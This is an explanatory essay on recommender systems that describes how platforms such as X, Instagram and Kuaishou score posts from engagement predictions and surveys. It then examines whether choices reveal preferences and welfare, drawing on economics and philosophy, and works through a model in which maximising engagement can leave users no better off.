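# Preferences, choices and welfare in recommender system design

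## What does a recommender system know about its users?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Social networks, news aggregators, online shops and streaming services all use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually has no query to work from. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, since readers cannot search for an event they have not heard about. The software therefore relies mostly on records of what the user and other people did earlier.

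Designers often read those records as showing what people want or what is good for them, but choice, preference and welfare are distinct. A choice is the act of taking one option from those a person has and notices. A preference is a person's judgement that one option is better than another, whether or not she acts on it. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her, and theories disagree about what it consists of.

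### From a pool of items to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and the rest from accounts found using models of her interests. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours or that she has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score, then makes some adjustments. For example, the default settings in the released code reduce the score by a quarter if the post is from an account she does not follow. The highest-scoring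 posts then go into the timeline, along with advertisements.

The formula that combines the predictions into a score is the value model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, describe the one behind the main feed of Instagram, which belongs to Meta, and write it as

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)$$

where $c$ is a candidate item, $p_j(c)$ is one prediction about it and $w_j$ is the weight on that prediction. (The real formula also multiplies some groups of terms, which they set aside.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment then scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the unlikely comment counts for as much as the likelier like. Weights can also be negative. X, in the notes to the code it released in May 2026, puts negative weights on the chances that a user will block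 or mute the author or report the post.

Other feeds work in similar ways and differ more in scale. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that first narrows the pool of short videos to between 10 and 100. Heavier models then predict how long the user will watch each video and whether she will finish it, like it, hide it or ask to see less like it. For Facebook's main Feed, Meta runs more than 100 prediction models, and it acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly measures whether a post is valuable to someone.

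Whoever sets the weights decides what counts as a good recommendation, and outsiders can rarely see those weights. The code that Bekavac and Mayer examined contains 30 weights, all with a default of zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere. They also report that in 2023 a commentator found a file in which one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster engaged with the reply. At Instagram, Chen and colleagues explain, engineers tune the weights with an automated search on live traffic, which tries different settings and keeps those that do best on a few top-level metrics.

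According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the most important inputs to these predictions are often just two rates: how often the user has engaged with similar items, and how often other users have engaged with this one. The Instagram figures support this. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking. A high prediction may therefore mean that the post suits her, or only that she likes nearly everything. To address this, they keep the raw prediction and add a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds her usual level. This makes the forecast more informative about the post, though it is still a forecast of behaviour.

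### Six kinds of metric

Platforms can measure more than clicks and likes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. It sorts the metrics platforms use into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | What it captures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
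| Retention | Whether and how often a person comes back to the platform | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action on an item | Click, like, comment, time spent watching |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same whoever views it | Spam score, toxicity score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one particular item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
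| User-level survey | An answer about a person's overall experience, attitudes or life | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being |
| User control | A setting or button that directly changes what the user will see | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Engagement, surveys and controls can be hard to tell apart. A like button resembles a control, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because other people can see the like and pressing the button does not directly set what comes next. A "see less" option is a survey question if the platform puts it to randomly chosen viewers, and a control if it sits under every post for anyone to press. The difference affects what conclusions the data can support, because a small fraction of users produces most of the engagement and some people use controls far more than others do. A random survey starts with a fair sample, though not everyone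 who sees the question will answer it. Quality scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on human labels or fixed rules, so they reflect someone else's judgement of the item rather than the user's.

Companies also use the six kinds for different purposes, which makes the common statement that platforms "maximise engagement" ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. The highest level consists of company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily active users. The second consists of the goals of individual teams, which companies often check with a holdout experiment that withholds new features from a random group for six to twelve months to measure lasting effects. The third consists of the metrics that companies use to decide whether to launch a feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest level is the value model, with its predicted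 clicks and likes.

Engagement matters most at the bottom level and retention at the top. According to Cunningham, executives would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users, and they rank by engagement because it brings people back. Experiments support at least part of this. In 2020 tests on Facebook and Instagram, users who received roughly chronological feeds for three months spent 20% and 10% less time on the platforms, respectively. So when a platform puts a large weight on predicted comments, the immediate reason may be that comments were correlated with return visits in earlier tests, rather than any theory of what users prefer.

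### Why platforms lean on behaviour

Behavioural data take almost no effort to collect. *BPR* (2012), an influential paper on learning rankings from such data, points out that software logs clicks, viewing times and purchases automatically, so users never have to state their tastes, and that nearly every information system already holds these records.

Survey answers are rare by comparison. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Its app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small box below the player, which viewers can answer with one tap. The box appears on about 0.5% of video views, because more frequent questions would annoy people, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the boxes. Kuaishou therefore gets at most one answer for every 10,000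 views, while every view leaves a record of how long somebody watched.

User controls provide little information about what most users want, because few people use them. Most of the platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use controls other than "follow". It is also hard to tell what people want when they leave a setting unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people switched it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Neither figure directly measures the share of people who want like counts hidden.

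Because platforms have few survey answers, they train a model on the items that people did rate and use it to predict what users would say about all the others. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys in this way. The predictions can be weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people actually gave. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests and now uses predicted answers in its value model. Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's previous rules of thumb picked out as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised that share to 63.2%.

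The survey model is trained to predict survey answers, but its inputs include the main system's engagement predictions, along with other features of the user and the video. It also predicts answers for viewers who never respond to a survey, and those predictions rest heavily on what these viewers and others clicked and watched.

### The behaviourist habit

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued that recommender systems researchers had turned a convenient reliance on behavioural data into a doctrine. They compared it to behaviourism, originally a school of psychology that studied only observable conduct. In their account, researchers favoured behavioural data over ratings, judged systems by experiments that counted user activity and seldom by asking people about their experience, and ignored people's stated preferences when these disagreed with their behaviour.

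A subscriber who gets value from Netflix and one who is addicted to it produce the same log. In a talk at the field's main conference in 2014, Neil Hunt of Netflix observed that the company's key metric, people watching films, could not distinguish between them.

Cunningham reports engineers' reply that users reveal their preferences by what they engage with, and that overriding those preferences with a judgement of quality is paternalistic. Engineers can also point to results. Ekstrand and Willemsen themselves quote an industry veteran who says implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always", and they accept that behavioural data predict behaviour very well. But if a recommender is judged by whether people click, a system trained on clicks has an advantage, and its success cannot show whether users were glad of what they got. The engineers' argument also needs the premise that users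 always choose the option with the highest utility, meaning the one that is best for them by their own standards. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) identifies this as a standing assumption of recommender design.

A decade later, the criticism still fits academic research quite well. Offline evaluation is the dominant method, as *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) confirms. A researcher hides part of a log of past interactions and checks how well an algorithm predicts the hidden part, without asking users anything. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of work on one narrower problem, found offline evaluation in 88% of the studies and user studies in 8%, while only one paper tested its ideas on a live system. Even careful work can shift between concepts such as welfare and choice. *The Value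 of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, then explains that its own model is about choice.

Meta and Kuaishou now use survey answers in ranking. X has moved the other way in at least one respect. It said in its May 2026 notes that it had removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb, and that one large model now learns what is relevant from each user's engagement history. X's ranking formula also treats "not interested" as an action to predict.

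### One user and three videos

To distinguish the measures, suppose a recommender system is choosing one of three videos for the only free slot in a user's feed: a clip of a street fight, a guitar lesson or a news explainer. It has two predictions for each video.

| | Street fight | Guitar lesson | News explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she watches | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Chance that she would say "more like this" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

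The first row shows predicted engagement, and the second shows her predicted answer to an item-level survey. The rows rank the two videos in opposite orders, so the weights in the value model will determine which one she sees. Neither row predicts which video would leave her better off. The fight might be a harmless distraction at the end of a long day, or it might keep her awake. The lesson might start a hobby she keeps for years, or become another thing she feels bad about not finishing.

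## How do preference, choice and welfare differ?

Standard economics joins choice, preference and welfare in a chain. People choose what they prefer, and getting what they prefer makes them better off. So if a person takes $x$ when she could have had $y$, then

$$x \text{ chosen over } y \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ preferred to } y \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ better for her than } y$$

and anyone who can observe her choices can work out what is good for her. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, describes this as economists' traditional view since Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham. He calls the theory empirically successful and notes that most economic policy rests on it, but adds that evidence from cognitive psychology and other fields now challenges it.

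Inferring preferences from choices, and welfare from preferences, is convenient for a platform because software automatically records only the choices. But either inference can fail without the other failing. A user may truly prefer a video that harms her, or watch one that benefits her without having preferred it to anything else.

### From choice to preference

The economist Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure, and to work only from restrictions on observable choice. The basic restriction is consistency: a person who ever takes $x$ from a set that includes $y$ never takes $y$ from a set that includes $x$. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger rule that also excludes longer cycles, and people whose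 choices obey it behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct such a function from a finite record of choices.

Economists now use these tools mainly for prediction. They estimate a utility function from observed choices, then apply it to new sets of options. A ranking model does much the same with a user's history. The procedure works whether or not the function corresponds to anything in the user's head, and the dispute is over whether to call the function her preference.

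*Private and Public Preferences* argues that the claim that actions reveal preferences is either a truism or false. A man who joins a riot reveals that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a tap on a video shows that the user would rather tap than not at that moment. Designers want to know more than this, such as whether she would like more videos of that kind.

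In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, to represent her welfare and to sum up what she thinks ought to happen. These differ when she acts from what Sen called commitment, for example when she does her duty and expects to be worse off for it. A smaller example is a social media user who likes every one of her cousin's holiday photographs out of loyalty but doesn't want the system to recommend more holiday photographs.

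The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects more generally that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed, because people act on their beliefs and preferences together. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Beck illustrates the problem with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly.

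Clickbait, like the wasabi, leads people to choose on a false belief. Suppose the news explainer in the three-video example is titled "Your rent is about to double" but concerns a law in another country. The user taps because she thinks the video is about her rent. With the same preferences and a true belief, she would have scrolled past. Watch time corrects some of these errors, but only those she notices. In this case she will probably leave after a few seconds, but if the video contains a false health claim that she goes on believing, she may watch to the end and press "like".

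A missing option causes a different error. If the system fills the example's one free slot with the street fight and she watches, she has chosen the fight over alternatives such as scrolling on or closing the app. Her choice doesn't show how she ranks the fight against the guitar lesson, because she never saw the lesson. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* draws on another part of Sen's work, his idea of capabilities, which are the things a person is able to do or be. What people observably do is only a subset of those. The problem is worse on a feed than in a shop because the software that learns from her choice also selected the options she saw.

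A preference ranks one thing above another, but someone acting out of habit may not have ranked anything. She may open an app whenever she waits for a bus and watch whatever starts playing. Settings give the clearest evidence of this. At Meta, far more people left like counts hidden when that was the default than chose to hide them when it wasn't. On a revealed preference view, people who leave a setting alone prefer not to bother changing it, but this is trivially true and doesn't help Meta decide which default to use.

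Weak self-control is harder to handle, because here the person does compare the options and then acts against her own judgement. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, point out that methods for inferring goals from behaviour commonly assume that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Such a method may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke. Random errors would average out with more data, but a user who watches fight clips at midnight against her better judgement errs in the same direction every night, so a longer log will reduce the model's uncertainty without making it more accurate.

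Self-control is also a problem for Hausman's definition of a preference. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he argues that economists mean a total ranking that includes everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Beck notes that people cannot choose against their preferences under this definition. Fanciullo responds in *On Sense and Preference* by distinguishing two senses of the word. A behavioural preference reflects all of a person's motives, so people always act on their strongest behavioural preference by definition. A genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels them. Someone who dreads the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioural preference for going and a genuine preference for staying at home.

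This account explains duty better than temptation. At midnight the fight clip may be what attracts the user, so Fanciullo would have to say that the user genuinely prefers it. She acts against her judgement that the lesson would be better to watch. That judgement is still a comparison of two options, and she still holds it while she watches the fight.

### The case for revealed preference

Economists still use revealed preference theory despite these objections, and some philosophers have recently defended it. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must consider people's beliefs, but only to describe the options correctly. On her proposal, as Beck reports it, an option should be described as the person believes it to be, including any believed feature whose presence or absence would change their choice. Sam then chose "what looks like avocado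 cream", and the clickbait victim chose "a video about my rent". Preferences can still be patterns in choice, as long as economists accurately describe the options people were choosing between.

Recommender designers could adopt something like this, since they know which title and thumbnail the user saw. Beck objects that the approach still relies on motives without calling them that. Someone's belief that an option has a certain feature changes her choice because she cares about that feature, so an economist who decides which features matter is already using information about what motivates her.

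Thoma also gives positive reasons for leaving mental states out of an account of preference. Economists can keep their subject separate from psychology, they don't have to commit to a particular theory of how people decide, and their models can apply to people who decide in different ways. A platform with a billion users has similar reasons. Beck replies that a mental account of preferences can have the same advantages if it defines a preference by what it does, just as anything that keeps time counts as a clock. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise treat preferences as real but unobserved, like electrons.

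Another objection is that if a preference is only a pattern of choice, it cannot explain any choice, since "she chose tea because she chose tea" is no explanation. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, scientists explain by showing that many facts fit a few patterns, and a utility function can do that without identifying a cause.

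Even someone who wants only to predict behaviour has a reason to care what causes it, because a prediction based on past choices can fail when circumstances change. Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days, but tea before an important meeting to keep her nerves down. Beck imagines an economist who has watched her only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits those observations perfectly, but it will make the wrong prediction on the morning of the meeting. A recommender trained on weeknight viewing may fail in the same way on a Saturday.

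Even if the defenders are right, their thesis is about what "preference" should mean in a science that explains and predicts choice. If a preference is by definition a pattern in choice, then choices always reveal preferences, but it becomes much less plausible that satisfying preferences makes people better off. Fanciullo thinks the traditional inference from choice to preference to welfare looks convincing because economists switch between two senses of "preference". Neither sense supports both steps, because choand reveals preference in the behavioural sense, whereas satisfying preferences tends to benefit people in the genuine sense. An engineer makes the same switch by saying that users reveal their preferences by clicking, and that the platform therefore gives them what is good for them.

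### From preference to welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why satisfying a preference need not benefit the person who holds it. People sometimes prefer things for the sake of others, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. For example, a user might watch hours of war footage because she thinks someone ought to bear witness. Watching may leave her worse off even if she prefers it on reflection and with full information.

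One common response is to count only the preferences people would hold if they were well informed and reasoned well. These are close to considered preferences, which are those a person would hold with adequate information, time to reflect and self-control. This handles the examples of clickbait and midnight fights, but not the war footage, because a perfectly rational person can still choose to suffer for others. It is also hard to know what an idealised version of someone would want, and Fanciullo doubts that getting it would always please the actual person. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2015) argues that economists who correct people's choices for error assume each person has a fully rational inner agent, with psychology as an outer shell that interferes with it, and take that agent's rationality as given. If no such agent exists, there may be no single set of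 true preferences to recover.

The view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences still has supporters. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* responds to the objection about inner agents and to several others, including the objection that nobody could reconstruct people's informed preferences.

Judging whether a preference is good for someone requires some idea of what "good for someone" means. Lyngs and colleagues list the three main kinds of theory. According to hedonist theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experiences. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

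These can differ about the three videos. Suppose the fight clip would give the user ten exciting minutes with no after-effects, the news explainer would interest her mildly, and the guitar lesson would mostly frustrate her. Suppose also that she has wanted to play the guitar for years, has a weak desire to follow the news, and would rather not be a person who watches fights. Finally, suppose the explainer would teach her something important about an election she will vote in, while one lesson would improve her playing only slightly.

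| Theory of welfare | Best | Second | Worst | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Street fight | News explainer | Guitar lesson | How pleasant the viewing is |
| Desire satisfaction | Guitar lesson | News explainer | Street fight | How much she wants it, on the whole |
| Objective list (knowledge, then achievement) | News explainer | Guitar lesson | Street fight | What she learns or accomplishes |

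The rankings depend on the invented facts as much as on the theories. A hedonist would have to subtract the next day's misery if the fight kept her awake, and might well put the lesson first if it led to twenty years of enjoyable playing. The theories may therefore disagree less about months of use than about ten minutes, which matters because a platform normally scores each video separately.

None of the theories implies that clicks are good in themselves. An engineer who defends engagement because people enjoy what they watch is relying on hedonism, while one who defends it because people get what they want is relying on desire satisfaction. Evidence for one defence may not support the other.

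Lyngs and colleagues imagine a meeting at a technology company where these positions become rival metrics. A libertarian designer wants to maximise engagement, and to check for addiction by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to do. A user researcher would rather minimise the regret users report when they look back on their past activity. The company's ethicist objects that people who regret one course of life might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people with no regrets may not realise what they missed. She would instead consult older users' experience or expert advice, which the libertarian finds patronising.

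The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a related distinction between two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more, during which the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more. They seem to have based their choice on how they remembered the trials, and the milder ending made them remember the longer one as less unpleasant.

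In the three-video example, the predicted chance of watching is closest to decision utility. A survey question after the video measures how the user remembers it. She might recall an hour of dull clips fondly because the last one was funny. A hedonist would care about how she felt throughout the hour, which neither measure records.

### Choices as evidence

Hausman thinks preferences do not constitute welfare but can be evidence of it under certain conditions. Fanciullo sets out three conditions: people must know enough about their options, exercise good judgement over them, and choose on the basis of their own interests. Checking these conditions does not require a complete theory of welfare. Hausman thinks economists can rely on platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, such as that having good friends typically makes people's lives better. He and McPherson argue that welfare economics needs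 only an evidential connection between preference and welfare, so it can do without any philosophical theory of well-being.

So some of the actions that recommender systems record are much better evidence of welfare than others. Someone who compares six guitars over a week before buying one probably meets Hausman's conditions fairly well, as does a viewer who searches for a film by name on a free evening. A viewer who sits through the next clip at midnight because it autoplayed knows little about the alternatives and is in no state to judge them. A value model that weights every minute of watching equally treats a minute of that clip as being as good evidence as a minute of the film.

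The condition about self-interest is the easiest to overlook, because people can have admirable reasons for not meeting it. They share appeals for missing persons, comment to defend a friend and follow campaigns that upset them. Even when they are well informed and think clearly, they may choose something other than what is best for themselves. A platform could have good reasons to support these choices, but raising the user's own welfare is not one of them.

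Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice itself as the standard. Their principle, as they put it in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what someone else would choose for him. The obstacle is that real people choose inconsistently, so they replace revealed preference with a more cautious relation:

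$$x\,P^*\,y \quad \text{if } y \text{ is never chosen when } x \text{ is available}$$

$x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, so one can use it to identify the best options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without sometimes contradicting the person's choices.

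Suppose the user always picks the lesson over the explainer when both are on her screen, but picks the lesson over the fight on Saturday mornings and the fight over the lesson at midnight. Then the lesson is unambiguously better than the explainer, but neither the lesson nor the fight is unambiguously better than the other. An analyst can rank more options by discarding choices made under an identifiable error. If the user chose the fight at midnight because a misleading thumbnail made it look like a music video, the analyst discards those choices, and the lesson becomes unambiguously better than the fight.

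Discarding choices requires a test for error. The thumbnail is an easy case because the user's belief was plainly false. Tiredness is harder, because her choices at midnight could mean either that she chooses badly then or that she wants different things. Discarding them means deciding that her other choices better reflect what she wants, which comes close to assuming the inner rational agent that Bernheim and Rangel's approach was meant to do without. The relation is also hard to infer in practice, because it depends on what people choose when both options are available, and a feed that shows one video at a time produces few such observations.

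Some people may defer to choice because they think choices are good evidence of welfare, in which case Hausman's conditions apply. Others may defer because they think people have a right to decide for themselves, in which case a choice can deserve respect even when it harms the chooser. This second reason is part of the argument about paternalism and doesn't support the claim that engagement measures welfare.

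The economist Robert Sugden goes further. He makes opportunity itself the goal and holds that more of it is always better for a person than less. Fanciullo objects that a life spent asleep could contain as much opportunity as any other, yet would hardly go as well. He still thinks opportunity might be practical to measure, since nobody can reliably observe genuine preferences. On a feed, opportunity would have to mean options that people notice and can reach, because a million unseen videos add very little.

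### Does recommender research have a coherent account?

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026), the same Beck who criticises revealed preference theory, argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Recommender systems are commonly described as software that estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description is also a moral justification, because it assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. They call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". Most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter to welfare, and vaguely invokes economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They propose an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundation.

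Others had said parts of this before. Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani published an essay in March 2022 on the nature of preferences in recommender systems. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises their point that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi had observed that the usual task of finding the best items is conceptually close to revealed preference. They used concepts from welfare economics to discuss how a system should balance the interests of users, suppliers, the platform and society, and did not regard the link with that field as a defect. But they warned that treating recommendation as predicting preferences neglects where the preferences come from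 and how easily they change.

There is good evidence that the charge fits much of the field. Offline evaluation dominates, so researchers usually test whether they can predict behaviour and seldom test whether anyone benefited. Even work that tries to improve on clicks can have the same problem. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes maximising welfare instead of clicks, using prices and a standard model of choice. The model assumes that the relative odds of choosing between two products do not depend on what else is on offer, which the paper acknowledges may not always hold. The paper does not address the larger problem that, if utilities are inferred from choices, a purchase the buyer regrets still counts as a gain.

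Borrowing more from economics will not automatically help. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that machine learning lacks a proper notion of social welfare and should take one from welfare economics. They are right that more accurate predictions do not by themselves produce better social outcomes. But they describe welfare economics as the study of how to allocate limited resources to self-interested agents, and self-interest is one of the conditions that Hausman says someone has to check.

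Khosrowi and Beck limit their criticism to "most" research, and there are exceptions. Ekstrand and Willemsen criticised the reliance on behaviour ten years earlier, Stray and colleagues wrote a long synthesis on building human values into these systems, and Anwar and colleagues questioned the assumption that users always choose what is best for them. The criticism also applies more directly to how researchers justify recommender systems than to why companies run them. A company that ranks by engagement because this brings people back does not need a theory of welfare unless it also claims to make its users better off.

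Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Recommender researchers are unlikely to settle the question, but they don't need to if Hausman and McPherson are right. Without a complete theory, a designer could still state which user actions she treats as evidence of welfare, under what conditions, and what result would change her mind, which is more than most papers offer.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which covers suggestions about where to go and how to get there, takes the more explicit approach. It treats revealed preferences as imperfect proxies for welfare and defines an individual's welfare through net utility. This definition does not specify how to measure utility, but it still changes the design. When it is unclear whether a suggestion would leave the user better off, the system should make a safer one, or make none and let her choose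 for herself.

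## Can longer use leave a user worse off?

If people always did what was best for them, a longer session on a platform would be a better one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how a platform can be wrong to treat longer sessions as better, even if it aims only to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the chips away.

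### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. Her impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Her reflective self looks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and knows roughly how the impulsive self will behave once it is open. Only the reflective self's gains and losses count as the user's utility.

The user goes through a stream of items, and four numbers determine what happens:

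- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of what she could have done instead in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

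Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

Every session starts with items the user wants. She consumes one for certain, another with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, so the expected total is $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$. Each item brings her $v$ and requires her to give up $W$, so together they are worth $(v-W)/(1-q)$. Impulse makes no difference at this stage, because she would continue without it.

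Then she has had enough. If the last item did not appeal to her impulsive self, she leaves immediately. If it did, she consumes another item and faces the same risk again, so the expected number of unwanted items is $p + p^2 + \dots = p/(1-p)$. Each one brings her nothing and costs her $W$. Adding the wanted and unwanted items gives

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

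as long as the utility is not negative. If it would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The table shows three versions of a feed with $W = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| Version of the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

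Both changes double the session from 5 items to 10. With the more interesting feed, the user gets twice as much out of her visit. With the feed that is harder to stop, she sees five items she wanted and five she didn't, and the losses cancel the gains. A platform that observes only session length cannot tell these two feeds apart. A larger test would measure the doubling more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

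### Why users quit abruptly

Suppose the platform can change only $p$, and its engineers raise it from zero in small steps. At $p = 0.5$ the expected session is 6 items long and worth 4. At $p = 0.75$ it is 8 items long and worth 2. The engineers see sessions get longer at every step until $p$ reaches 5/6, where the expected session is 10 items long and worth nothing. If they raise $p$ any further, the reflective self expects to lose by visiting and stops opening the app. The engineers get no warning before session length drops from 10 to 0, because it had risen at every earlier step.

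Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When only $p$ varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. As long as her utility is positive, the platform can increase engagement by raising $p$ slightly, which lengthens her sessions without driving her away. This could explain why some people use an app heavily and then quit "cold turkey" by deleting their accounts.

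The sudden collapse depends on all users being alike. If some have better things to do than others, those with the highest $W$ leave first, and the platform loses visitors gradually while the sessions of those who stay get longer. A platform that also tracks how many people come back would therefore have a clue that session length doesn't provide.

### When engagement and utility rise together

Moreish content is not always bad. A gripping documentary may be both harder to stop and better to watch than a dull one. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting an item's value rise with its moreishness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $v = 2 + 0.8p$ while $W$ stays at 1 and $q$ at 0.8.

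| $p$ | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.90 (approximately) | 13.6 | 0 |

Up to $p = 0.5$, engagement is a good guide to the user's utility, since the better content more than makes up for the occasional unwanted item. After that, sessions keep getting longer while the user gets less out of them. At $p = 0.75$ she spends 60% more time than she did at the start and is no better off. Maximizing engagement again leaves her with zero utility. If value rose more slowly with moreishness (by less than $0.2p$ with these numbers), her utility would fall from the start.

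So a platform's engineers may correctly find that their first few improvements in engagement also make users happier, and then keep optimising past the point where this is true. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the highest utility possible if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Session lengths alone cannot show whether a real platform meets these conditions.

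They suggest several ways to find out. For example, a platform could ask people about their sessions afterwards and compare the answers with the length of each session. If $p$ is larger than $q$, the longest sessions are mostly the result of impulse, so utility eventually falls as sessions get longer. If $q$ is larger, utility eventually rises.

Another way is to interrupt people. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with no value and no moreishness that leaves the user's desire for more content unchanged. If reminders replace one item in ten on the feed that is hard to stop using ($p = 5/6$), the expected session shrinks from 10 items to about 8.6, and the user's utility rises from 0 to about 1.4. On the original feed, where $p = 0$, the same reminders would lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4, because she has no trouble stopping and the reminders are a nuisance.

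Autoplay should have the opposite effect to a break, since it starts the next item before the user has thought about whether to continue. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes, but had no effect on the time between sessions. This is consistent with a fall in $p$. But we cannot tell from the viewing records whether people wanted those 21 minutes, and having to press a button may also have ended some sessions they would have been glad to continue.

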